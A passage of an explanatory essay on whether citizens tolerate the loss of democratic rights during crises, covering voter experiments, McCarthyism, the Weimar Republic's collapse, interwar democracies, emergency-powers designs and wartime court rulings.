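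This is some of the best evidence that people will tolerate losing their own liberties, because it comes from real votes by people who lived under the restrictions. But the study can't rule out a modest backlash, with losses smaller than three or four points, according to the published abstract in UC Merced's *Professor Anil Menon Publishes Article with The University of Chicago Press Journals* (2026). That is about the size of the penalty in Graham and Svolik's realistic contests, and could decide a close election. The restrictions had also ended more than a year before the 2023 vote, so some residents' anger may have faded by then. And if people on both sides of the line disliked the emergency equally, the comparison would not show it.

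### One violation at a time

A single violation may not tell voters much about a politician's intentions, so they may reasonably wait to see what he does next. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, therefore had 4,234 Americans read about an invented governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one the participants said whether they would vote to recall him (remove him before the end of his term).

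Political theorists have suggested that such a governor could start with small violations, so that people don't notice where he is heading, or with a serious one, so that whatever he does later looks moderate by comparison. Yeung had a separate group rate how much each of the six violations harmed democracy. They rated abolishing the bipartisan election commission as the most harmful and stopping election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities as the least. Yeung then showed some respondents the violations from mildest to worst, some from worst to mildest, and some in a mixed order. A fourth group read about a governor who made controversial decisions, such as vetoing a bill, but broke no democratic rules.

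When the governor started with his worst violation, 52% of respondents voted at once to recall him, compared with 30% when he started with the mildest. After two violations the figures were about 68% and 46%. The mixed order worked about as well for him as gradual escalation. By the end, only 18% or 19% of each of the three groups had refused every time to recall him, so the order no longer mattered. But a real governor could use the extra months before a recall to make himself harder to remove.

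These results look much better for democracy than Graham and Svolik's, but 60% of the fourth group also voted at some point to recall a governor who had broken no democratic rules. The violations therefore account for only about 21 percentage points of the willingness to remove a governor. The recall question also made the choice easier, because respondents did not have to vote for the other party's candidate and the governor never got to justify himself.

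Yeung's results also complicate the idea that hatred of the other party makes people excuse their own. Respondents who felt much warmer toward their own party than toward the other were only slightly more likely to support the governor throughout. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap raised the chance by two to five percentage points. Independents were no quicker than partisans to recall him, and they were slower when he began with the worst violation. Graham and Svolik, by contrast, had found independents the most willing to punish rule-breakers. But in Yeung's experiment the governor also shared the independents' policy views, so they had more to lose by removing him.

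### Disapproval that does not change votes

Research based on votes may exaggerate how much people tolerate violations of democratic rules, because a voter can dislike what her party has done and still consider the other party worse. Three experiments with about 8,800 Americans in 2021 and 2022 measured support for the parties as well as voting intentions. In one, respondents imagined that a party had won a congressional election in their state either fairly or by cheating, through misinformation or mail-ballot fraud. When their own party cheated, the share who said they would vote for the other party next time rose by only 6.4 percentage points compared with a fair win. But support for their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale, and support for the other party rose by 8.

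Subtler violations had much smaller effects. When respondents read that their party had gerrymandered election districts (redrawn them to its own advantage), their support for the party fell by about 4 points, and the share who would vote for the other party rose by 2 points. There was some evidence that people took the news more seriously when it came from a television channel that favored their own party, but most of the differences were too small to be sure of.

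This is good evidence that partisans care whether their side cheats, but it is less reassuring about whether they can stop the cheating. Disappointed supporters might stop donating, stay at home on election day or choose someone else in a primary. In the experiments, most of those who abandoned their party's candidate preferred an independent when one was available. Voting for an independent or staying at home hurts the rule-breaker only half as much as voting for his opponent. The researchers also measured people's feelings right after they read about the cheating, and the disappointment may have faded soon afterwards.

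Real politicians often justify what they do by pointing to the other party's conduct. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 66% of Republican voters approved of their party's plans to redraw districts to gain an advantage in the 2026 elections, and only 11% disapproved. Californians then voted to redraw their own districts temporarily in response to Republican redistricting in Texas. Voters on both sides could tell themselves they were defending fair representation against opponents who had already abandoned it.

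Studies of hypothetical violations may make voters look more principled than they are. *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality* (2026), a study in the Danish journal *Politica*, compares support for real and hypothetical violations in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. Support for the real ones was substantially higher, but it was easier to reduce. People may have accepted a politician's excuse without thinking much about it, in which case a good counterargument could change their minds. A review in the same journal, *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), concludes that most voters still put party loyalty above democratic principles.

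### Trading democracy for money or safety

Voters may also give up democratic principles for a better standard of living. Northwestern University (2026), announcing a study of this question by two of its researchers, said that money often matters more to American voters than their commitment to democratic norms. The study's conclusions are more cautious. In *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, Mortenson and Nisbet (2025) asked 623 Americans to choose repeatedly between two invented countries that varied in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. Each of these could be good for everyone, favor people like the respondent, or put them at a disadvantage.

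On average, respondents preferred countries that treated everyone equally, even to countries that favored people like them. But the economy affected how they judged a country's other features. They chose a country more than half the time if everyone's needs were met, even if its laws treated people unequally, but less than 55% of the time if people like them were poor there, even if its laws were fair.

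Part of this pattern shows only that people don't want to be poor. They would avoid a poor country with fair courts even if they valued fair courts as much as ever. Mortenson and Nisbet found that the importance of the three democratic features varied with economic conditions, but they acknowledge that their statistics can't show whether hardship makes people care less about rights or the loss of rights changes how much they care about prosperity. No one in the experiment had to decide whether to give up a right they already had for more money.

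*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that people would choose a country without free elections only if their own income at least tripled. In the paper's own experiments, respondents in six countries, including Egypt, India and the United States, compared invented countries that differed in ten ways. They generally preferred a country with free and fair elections even if it was poorer, had worse health care or was more corrupt. They were more willing to give up civil liberties and checks on the government in exchange for other benefits.

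Respondents would generally give up elections only for safety. They tended to prefer a "very safe" country without free elections to a "very dangerous" country with them, and this preference varied little between the six countries. This supports the pessimists' claim that danger weakens people's commitment to democracy more than other hardships do. But the respondents were choosing between extremes, and they knew that the country without elections was safe. A leader who proposes the same exchange can only promise safety, and if he fails to provide it, people can no longer vote him out.

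## Whether leaders or the public start the loss of rights

People can trade elections for safety only if someone offers them the trade. In experiments, researchers make the offer. In a real crisis, politicians, generals and officials make it, sometimes because the public demands it and sometimes for reasons of their own. A country needs more tolerant citizens if the public usually pushes leaders into repression, but if leaders usually start it, restraining them will help more than teaching citizens to be tolerant.

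### The theory that leaders protect liberty

In the 1950s and 1960s, many American political scientists thought the danger to rights came from the public. According to the elitist theory of democracy, most citizens support free speech in general but would deny it to people they dislike. The theory held that elites are better educated, deal with opponents regularly and have learned to respect the rules, so liberty is safest when they make the decisions and most other people stay out of politics. Herbert McClosky, who compared delegates to the 1956 party conventions with ordinary voters, concluded in 1964 that democracy survives partly because the people who understand its principles least are seldom active in politics.

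The theory's best evidence came from Samuel Stouffer's 1954 survey, which introduced the questions about communists and atheists that the GSS later adopted. Interviewers worked from May to July, around the time of televised Senate hearings on a dispute between the army and Joseph McCarthy, the Wisconsin senator who had accused government employees of communist sympathies for four years. According to Blum and Kalven (1956), in *The Art of Opinion Research*, more than 500 interviewers put 85 questions to about 5,000 members of the public and 1,500 community leaders. Two polling organizations each questioned about half of the respondents and got very similar results. Each leader held one of 14 positions, such as mayor, bar association president or head of a large labor union, in a city of 10,000 to 150,000 people, according to the archived version of the survey, Stouffer's *Communism, Conformity,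 and Civil Liberties Study, 1954* (1984).

The leaders were more tolerant than the public on almost every question. They were about twice as likely to be willing to let an admitted Communist make a speech, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Liberties Upheld More by Community Leaders Than General Public, Stouffer Says* (1955). Only 2.3% of the public would have placed no restrictions on a Communist's rights, as Stevens (2019) notes in *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism*. But lawyers were harsher than the public toward witnesses who refused to testify about their friends, and 11% of leaders thought Communists were especially likely to be Jewish, compared with 5% of the public.

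Stouffer's results show that the public was intolerant, but not that it was demanding repression. Thirty percent could not name a single member of Congress who was investigating communism, not even McCarthy. Stouffer wrote that Americans "do not lie awake nights worrying about either communists or civil liberties". About 85% said they themselves had freedom of speech. People who feel free and aren't very worried are unlikely to campaign for new laws, but also unlikely to object when somebody else proposes them.

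### Who was behind the anti-communist laws

After the Second World War, many American states passed laws against communists, such as bans on holding public jobs or appearing on the ballot. In *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, Gibson (1988) used these laws to test the elitist theory. If public intolerance had caused these laws, states with less tolerant citizens should have passed harsher ones.

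Gibson scored how repressive each state's laws were between 1945 and 1965. He then used Stouffer's interviews to calculate the average tolerance of the public in 36 states and of community leaders in 26, and estimated this equation:

Repression = *β*<sub>1</sub> × mass tolerance + *β*<sub>2</sub> × elite tolerance + error

Gibson measured everything in standard deviations so that the two effects would be comparable. The estimated effect of tolerance on repressive laws was −0.06 for the public and −0.35 for leaders. Suppose two states have equally tolerant citizens, but one state's leaders are average in tolerance and the other's are one standard deviation more tolerant. If the scores follow a bell curve and the first state ranks in the middle for repressive laws, the second should rank at about the 36th percentile. The same difference in the public's tolerance would move a state only to about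 the 48th. Gibson concluded that elites, not the masses, were generally responsible for the repression.

The statistician David Freedman pointed out in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* that the gap between −0.06 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance, so the data can't show that leaders mattered more than the public. Stouffer held his interviews in 1954, after some of the laws had passed, so leaders may have become less tolerant because they worked under those laws. Freedman also questioned whether Gibson could treat the states as independent cases, since legislatures often copy each other's bills.

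A comparison between states can also detect only causes that vary between them. If nearly everyone in every state was willing to restrict Communists, the public's intolerance may have made all the laws possible without explaining why some states passed more than others. Gibson's result is therefore better evidence against the claim that elites resist repression than against the claim that the public permits it.

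*Red Scare Politics*, a more detailed history of California between 1940 and 1970, also concludes that pressure from above and pressure from below came together. In Washington, however, leaders acted early. President Truman began his loyalty program in 1947, three years before McCarthy became famous. According to The New Republic, the program had screened more than five million federal employees by 1956, of whom nearly 3,000 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned under pressure. Private employers joined in. Hollywood studio executives announced in 1947 that they would not knowingly employ a Communist. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) describes how accusers linked hundreds of people in Hollywood to communism.

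### What politicians thought the public wanted

Many senators disliked McCarthy's methods but said so only in private, because colleagues who spoke up seemed to lose their seats for it. In 1950 McCarthy campaigned against two senators who had opposed him, Millard Tydings of Maryland and Scott Lucas of Illinois, the Democratic majority leader. Both lost, and other politicians took this as proof that the voters were on McCarthy's side.

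Berinsky and Lenz (2014), in *Red Scare?*, tested whether McCarthy's campaigning hurt Democratic candidates. They used county and state election results from across the twentieth century to estimate how well each Democrat would normally have done, then compared the estimates with the real results. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that they identified 12 Senate races in 1950 and 1952 in which McCarthy campaigned against the Democrat. The Democrat seemed to do worse because of him in only three of them, in Maryland, Illinois and Arizona, and did better than expected in a larger number. Voters had turned against Democrats in general, so Tydings and Lucas might have lost even if McCarthy had not campaigned against them.

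Politicians were not entirely wrong about public opinion, though. In January 1954 Gallup found that 50% of Americans had a favorable view of McCarthy and 29% an unfavorable one, though people may have liked him without voting on that basis. The public then turned against him, and his support fell to 34% by June, during the hearings. The Senate did not censure him until December, about six months later.

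This complicates the third step of the pessimistic argument, in which leaders count on the public's consent. Leaders can only act on the consent they expect, which may be more than the public would give. Officials made a similar mistake in 1942 if they judged public opinion about Japanese Americans by the most hostile farming districts.

### How Germany lost its democracy

Pessimists' most famous example is the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, where support for the Nazi Party rose sharply during the Great Depression.

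| Parliamentary election | Nazi vote | Communist vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 10.6% | 76% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 13.1% | 82% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 14.3% | 84% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 16.9% | 81% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 12.3% | 89% |

Leaders' decisions between these elections mattered at least as much. In March 1930 the governing coalition broke up over how to pay for unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg, a conservative former field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Center Party as chancellor without a majority in parliament. Article 48 of the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, which parliament could revoke. When it revoked one in July, Hindenburg dissolved parliament two years early, and in the election that followed the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. By 1932 Hindenburg was issuing more than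 ten decrees for every law that parliament passed. In July 1932 the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree to remove the elected government of Prussia, where three-fifths of Germans lived.

The Nazis lost two million votes in the November 1932 election. Papen, a former chancellor, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen expected the conservative ministers to control Hitler.

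On February 27 an arsonist set fire to the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, ended the privacy of mail and telephone calls, and let the police hold people without trial. The police arrested thousands of Communists during an election campaign, while Nazi stormtroopers attacked other opponents. Even so, the Nazis won less than half the vote on March 5 and needed their conservative partners, the German National People's Party, for a majority of seats.

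The cabinet then planned a law that would let it govern without parliament for four years and depart from the constitution. One purpose was to free Hitler from bargaining with his coalition partners, according to Wikipedia's *Enabling Act of 1933*, yet they supported it. The law needed a two-thirds majority. The Nazis kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats out of the chamber, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers* describes armed Nazi guards inside and outside the building. Hitler falsely told the deputies that he would use the new powers only in emergencies, according to *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* from German History in Documents and Images. On March 23 they passed the law by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it.

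About 92 of the votes in favor came from the Center Party and its Bavarian sister party. If all those deputies had voted no, the law would have received about 65% of the votes, just short of the two-thirds it needed. Hitler might have taken full power anyway, but he could not have claimed that parliament had legally given it to him.

Voters made the Nazis the largest party but never gave them a majority. The conservatives around Hindenburg accustomed Germans to government by decree, and they put Hitler in office when his support was falling. The Catholic parties supplied the votes in parliament that made the dictatorship look lawful, which their voters had not asked them to do. Just before the election, the Center Party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, promised in a speech in Cologne never to tolerate one party's monopoly over Germany. Less than three weeks after the election, his deputies voted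 to give Hitler that power.

### Why deputies gave up their own power

The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff studied this vote alongside the French parliament's decision in July 1940 to give full powers to Marshal Pétain. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), he argues that the three usual explanations (fear, misjudgment and sympathy with the new ruler) are incomplete or misleading. He explains why in a later essay, *Abdication and political collapse*, published in Politika.

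Fear alone doesn't explain why the Catholic deputies voted for the Enabling Act, because the Social Democrats were in more danger and still voted no. It is hard to believe that the Catholic deputies misjudged the Nazis, because a confidential memo for Center Party officials had already mentioned rumors that the Nazis would eliminate the party. On the morning of the vote, Brüning called the bill the most monstrous thing anyone had ever asked of a parliament. Sympathy for the Nazis doesn't fit either, because the deputies agonized over the decision, and three of them, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, spoke against the bill at a party meeting that afternoon.

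Ermakoff thinks that most of the deputies were unsure what to do and took their lead from each other. Kaas told them that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". Once they expected the party to vote yes, even the bill's strongest opponents in the party voted for it.

When people watch one another before deciding, the outcome can depend on a few of them. Imagine ten deputies, one of whom will vote no whatever happens. The second will vote no if at least one other person does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth. The first deputy's no vote brings in the second, then the third, until all ten have voted no. Now suppose the second deputy is slightly more cautious and will vote no only after two others have. Nobody follows the first deputy, and the group votes nine to one in favor, even though its members' opinions are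 almost the same as before.

Fear could still matter if Ermakoff is right. People can react differently to the same danger, and the deputies may have dreaded standing alone because of the stormtroopers outside. But he gives a good reason not to treat a lopsided vote as proof that nearly everyone agreed.

### Crowded streets and private opinions

Germany may also be an unusual case. Bermeo's essay *Getting Mad or Going Mad?* notes that 26 of the 28 states in Europe were parliamentary democracies in 1920 and 13 of those had become dictatorships by 1938. In her book *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003), she studied 20 cases, including every democracy that collapsed in Europe between the wars, the South American democracies that fell to right-wing dictatorships after the Cuban Revolution, and three democracies that survived serious crises. She found that people's political preferences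 were surprisingly stable, except in Germany. Democracies collapsed mainly because elites became polarized and mistook the actions of a few people for what most people wanted.

Bermeo distinguishes polarization in public places, such as strikes, marches and street fights, from changes in what people privately believe. If a hundred thousand demonstrators fill the center of a capital every day for a week, a general may decide that the country is close to civil war, but in a city of three million they are about 3% of the residents.

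Election results can mislead in the same way. Suppose a radical party wins 10 of 100 votes. At the next election, 50 more people vote for the first time, and 25 of them choose the radicals. The party's share rises from 10% to 23%, although none of the original voters has changed their mind. Rising turnout explains some of the Nazis' gains, but millions of people also switched to them from conservative and liberal parties.

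Bermeo acknowledges that ordinary people often let dictators take over, but she puts more weight on whether party leaders will break with violent or undemocratic allies and cooperate with their rivals. She calls this "distancing capacity". Wikisum's *Bermeo*, a set of notes by an anonymous student, criticizes her for spending too little time on where this capacity comes from. That objection is fair if the idea is supposed to predict which democracies will survive.

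The political scientist Larry Bartels reaches a similar conclusion about Europe since 2000. In *The populist phantom* (2025) he writes that public opinion on the issues populists care about has been fairly stable for decades, and that the average vote share of right-wing populist parties has grown by less than half a percentage point a year. These parties have done well in Switzerland, where trust in politicians is unusually high, and were slow to appear in Spain and Portugal, where populist attitudes were more common. Bartels thinks their success depends more on their leaders, the electoral system and the failures of mainstream parties than on changes in people's beliefs.

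Hungary is Bartels's main example of democratic backsliding. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in 2010, largely because the governing Socialists were corrupt and unpopular. The electoral system turned this into two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution. In *What crisis of democracy?* (2023), an interview with the journalist Paul Rosenberg, Bartels says that Fidesz's supporters before the election were ordinary conservatives, and that hostility to immigrants predicted who voted for the party only after Orbán had begun to campaign against immigrants.

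Bartels calls this an "elitist account", but he thinks that elites do most of the damage to democracy, whereas the theorists of the 1950s thought that elites protected it from the public. In both accounts the public is mostly passive. This is less reassuring than Bartels suggests, because Hungarians also gave Fidesz two-thirds of the seats in 2014, 2018 and 2022. By then the government had tilted the electoral rules and the media in its favor, but millions of people still voted for a party whose record they could see.

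### What leaders owe to their voters

Someone who blames the public can accept nearly all of this and still argue that voters limit which choices leaders have. Hindenburg would have had little reason to appoint Hitler if the Nazis had still held only 12 seats in parliament. In July 1932, before the Nazis controlled the police, 13.7 million people freely voted for them. The Nazis and the Communists, who also wanted to abolish the republic, together won more than half of the vote, so the democratic parties could not form a majority. Not all of those voters wanted a dictatorship, but both parties were open about their contempt for parliament.

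Economic hardship produced some of these votes, in Germany and elsewhere. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) found in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* that far-right parties gained more where economies had shrunk more over several years. The effect was greatest in countries that had lost the First World War, had a short history of democracy, or made it easy for small parties to enter parliament.

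Even a passive public affects what leaders do, by shaping what they expect from voters and giving them no reason to stop. Svolik's research suggests that politicians in a polarized country are often right not to fear punishment from voters. McCarthy's colleagues overestimated his power over elections, but they could not have made that mistake if the public had clearly opposed him.

But votes for extremists explain few of the other collapses between the wars. In Italy the king made Mussolini prime minister in 1922, when the Fascists had about 35 of 535 seats. Marshal Piłsudski seized power in Poland in a coup, and the king of Romania dismissed elected governments. In Estonia and Latvia, right-wing governments staged coups in 1934, supposedly to keep more extreme rivals out.

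### Democracies that survived the depression

Comparing countries that stayed democratic through a crisis with those that did not is a better test than studying the failures alone. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) identifies 44 periods of democracy worldwide between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown. It focuses on 27 countries in Europe and the former British settler colonies.

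| At least ten years of democracy before the First World War? | Survived | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 0 |
| No | 3 | 12 |

The three newer democracies that survived were Sweden, Finland and, until 1938, Czechoslovakia. After Cornell and colleagues accounted for other differences, economic crisis by itself did little to explain which democracies collapsed. This fits with the finding that hardship helped the far right, because an extremist party can gain votes without gaining power.

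Denmark's economy depended heavily on trade, and the depression badly damaged its farms and industry. On January 30, 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of the four main Danish parties agreed on a large package of economic measures. When the Conservatives' youth wing began to wear fascist-style uniforms, the party's leader denounced the wing and had a moderate replace its head. The Danish Nazis won only 1.9% of the vote in 1939, and 2.1% in 1943 under German occupation.

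Belgian democracy faced a greater threat. The Rexists, a Catholic movement influenced by fascism, won more than a tenth of the vote in 1936. When their leader, Léon Degrelle, ran in a Brussels by-election in April 1937, the other parties united behind Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland. Even the Communists supported him, and so did the Catholic Church. Degrelle lost by about four to one, and his movement declined.

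German conservatives had done the reverse when they brought Hitler into government. The contrast suggests that party leaders can decide the outcome, but their tasks differed. Danish politicians had to isolate a party with 2% of the vote, while the Nazis had a third. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of good leadership from that of other advantages of a long democratic history, because the older democracies were richer and had stronger civic associations and voters who were more loyal to the established parties.

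Some democracies survived but restricted people's rights. Finland, which had fought a civil war in 1918, passed laws against Communists in 1930 under pressure from the far-right Lapua Movement, then suppressed the movement when it turned to rebellion. Cornell and colleagues count a country as democratic if parties genuinely compete for power in elections, even if it restricts free speech or minority rights. By that standard, the United States was still a democracy in 1942, when it sent Japanese Americans to internment camps.

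## What courts and legislatures do in an emergency, and whether the powers end

The fourth step of the pessimistic argument is that courts and legislatures give way and the emergency powers outlast the crisis. The German parliament gave way completely in March 1933, but most emergencies are less dramatic. A government asks for extra powers, legislators agree, judges hesitate, and months or years later somebody has to decide whether the powers should end. The outcome depends a great deal on who decides and how many votes are needed.

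### How an emergency begins and ends

Under a 1955 law, the French cabinet can declare a state of emergency by decree, but it lapses after 12 days unless parliament extends it. Article 16 of the constitution is more drastic and leaves the decision to the president. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961, when generals in Algiers rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, but de Gaulle kept the powers for five months.

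The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets American presidents declare an emergency on their own, but they must renew it every year. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bypass the president in this way, so Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto.

In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. In one poll cited by Weitzman (2021), 37% of Americans approved and 55% disapproved. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. Every president since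 Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

Courts can review whether an emergency exists and whether a particular measure is lawful, but judges usually leave the first question to the government. When the House of Lords ruled in 2004 against detaining only foreign suspects, eight of the nine judges still accepted that Britain faced a public emergency.

### Who should decide

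The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that no constitution could control a real emergency. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that lawmakers can't foresee what an extreme danger will look like or how to overcome it, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules stop applying, and that person holds the real power whatever the constitution says. Schmitt defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court in 1932 and joined the Nazi Party the following year.

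A constitution can't list every emergency in advance, but it can give different people the tasks of declaring an emergency, using the powers and deciding when they end, as the Roman Republic did. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, which gave him a reason to refuse unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for six months at most and depended on the Senate for money. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none of them stayed past the limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the limits, but they had armies loyal to them personally.

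Posner and Vermeule also want the executive to lead in an emergency, though for practical reasons. They think power should move from the states to the federal government, and from Congress and the courts to the president, because a president can act faster. Judges could uphold any emergency measure that had some rational basis. Posner and Vermeule accept that presidents will sometimes abuse this freedom, but they think the extra security is worth it. They also doubt that judges can correct for public panic, since judges live through the same crisis and know less about it than the government does.

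The legal historian Geoffrey Stone reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Perilous Times* (2004), a history of free speech in six American crises from 1798 to the Vietnam War. He argues that the government restricted dissent more than it needed to in all six, and that Americans later regretted it. During the First World War it prosecuted about 2,000 people for speaking or writing against the war or the draft. The Socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a speech, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Debs ran for president from prison in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes, and President Harding released him the next year.

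Stone's history is strong evidence that deference does serious harm, but weaker evidence that judges could have known better at the time, because people who regret a policy after the war already know that the feared sabotage never came. Hindsight does not explain away the problem in the Korematsu case, though. Judges who defer to the government rely on it to tell them what it knows, and in that case government lawyers withheld the reports that contradicted the army.

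### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wants governments to have emergency powers, because he thinks a government that seems helpless after an attack will lose public support and sacrifice rights anyway. But he doesn't trust judges to restrain a panic, or a simple majority of legislators to end one. Under his proposal, the executive may act alone for a week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for two or three months. After that, each extension lasts two months and needs a larger majority than the one before, up to 80%.

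Suppose a government holds 55 seats in a legislature of 100.

| Stage | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government needs | "No" votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| First extension | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| Second extension | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| Every later extension | 80 | 25 | 21 |

Suppose that all 55 government members always vote yes, and that 40 of the 45 opposition members join them at first. Every two months, ten of those opposition members switch to no. The yes votes then total 95, 85, 75 and 65, so the government wins the first three votes and loses the fourth, about six months after the attack. If each extension needed only a simple majority, the 55 government members could renew the emergency until the next election without any opposition votes.

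Ackerman expects the rule to restrain the president from the start, because a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. It also helps legislators who want to end the emergency but fear looking weak. They can vote yes twice, praise the government for restoring order, and then vote no. Since legislators can't judge an emergency if the government controls the information, Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees.

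He checked whether Congress had enough potential opponents by using the American Civil Liberties Union's scores for the Congress that passed the Patriot Act. In the House, 115 members had voted with the organization at least 80% of the time, and 88 "no" votes would block an 80% majority. But the scores cover many civil liberties issues, and members may be less principled in the weeks after an attack.

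In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object to leaving the ordinary Constitution behind at all, even under careful rules. Ackerman himself admits that his plan has no chance as a constitutional amendment in the United States and suggests passing much of it as a statute. But Congress can repeal a statute by a simple majority if the president agrees, and both are most likely to want to do so just after an attack.

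### What judges do in wartime

Lawyers who study the Supreme Court often contrast *Korematsu* with *Ex parte Milligan*. The Court decided *Milligan* in 1866, when the Civil War was already over. It overturned the death sentence that a military commission had given an Indiana civilian during the war, and declared that the Constitution applies "equally in war and in peace". Most legal scholars concluded from cases like these that judges give way to the government in wartime. This view is known as the crisis thesis, and until 2005 nobody had tested it on a large number of cases.

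*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) analyzes every civil rights and civil liberties case the Court decided over about sixty years. It compares wartime cases with similar peacetime ones because, if weaker claims reach the Court in wartime, more people could lose even if the justices are as protective as ever.

"The Supreme Court During Crisis" (2005) found that during a war or another international crisis, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against rights claims in cases unrelated to the crisis. A man who challenged an ordinary police search, for example, was more likely to lose because the country was at war. The paper found no effect in cases about the war itself. It suggests that in those cases the justices stop weighing rights against security and ask whether the president and Congress have followed the proper procedure.

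Several famous rulings fit that explanation. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority from Congress to do so. In 2006 it rejected President Bush's military commissions for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, largely because they did not follow the rules Congress had set. Congress authorized new commissions within four months. A court that insists on procedure can make a president ask Congress for permission, but this does little to protect rights when Congress is also willing to restrict them.

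The finding about war cases is less certain than the one about ordinary cases because the Court decides few cases about a war, and a small sample can hide a real effect. Some war cases also have no peacetime equivalent, such as those over an army commander's order for an ethnic group to leave the coast. In later research on cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party, justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars. If the government would win 60 of every 100 justices' votes in peacetime, it would win 68 in wartime, and 32 would still go against it.

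The effect may also be brief. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after September 11, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms. In June 2004 it ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in court and that an American citizen held as an enemy fighter was entitled to a hearing. These rulings came after the prisoners had spent more than two years in detention, but they went against the government while it was still fighting the war on terrorism.

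### Telling people that a measure is unconstitutional

A ruling against the government may matter more if it turns the public against a policy. In March 2020 Adam Chilton, Kevin Cope, Charles Crabtree and Mila Versteeg tested a mild version of this idea on about 3,000 Americans. They asked about eight policies for fighting the pandemic, including holding sick people in government facilities, forcing health workers to work, banning religious services and making it a crime to spread misinformation. They told a random half of the respondents that the policies might violate the Constitution. Even in that half, a majority supported all eight.

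At the height of a crisis, a constitutional argument alone does not seem to make a popular measure unpopular. But these respondents had only heard from a questionnaire that a policy *might* be unconstitutional, when hardly any politicians were saying so. A Supreme Court ruling would carry more authority and give opposition politicians something to campaign on. Judges can also stop a policy that the public likes, if officials obey them.

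### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney, who found democracies 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, argue that an emergency is an ideal tool for a leader who wants to weaken democracy, because it lets the leader bypass the usual limits on power while appearing to respect the constitution. An earlier version of their study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same period and number of countries. The result therefore depends on statistical choices.

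Emergencies may result from a democracy's troubles as well as cause them. Storms help separate the two because they strike strong and weak democracies alike. Habibur Rahman, Nejat Anbarci and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu found in *Storm Autocracies* (2022) that island countries became somewhat more autocratic after severe storms. This suggests that emergencies can themselves damage democracy, although the change may also come from storms destroying homes and making people depend on government aid.

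Leaders can also rule by decree without formally declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi has in effect done this by using so many presidential orders and similar measures. Studies that count only declared emergencies leave out such cases.

The pandemic let researchers compare many governments facing the same danger. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, tracked emergency measures in 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. It counted seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature, restrictions on the media and measures with no time limit. In its report on 2020, V-Dem judged that most democracies had acted responsibly, but nine had committed major violations and 23 had committed moderate ones. Autocracies did much worse. Researchers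 who analyzed the data found no sign that violating democratic standards was associated with fewer Covid deaths. Many of these violations would therefore fail the tests of necessity and effectiveness.

*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) suggests why emergency declarations are a poor guide to repression. Some autocracies can do whatever they like without declaring an emergency, while strong democracies may avoid declaring one because voters dislike it. Governments also copy their neighbors when deciding whether to declare an emergency.

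### What the ratchet effect claims

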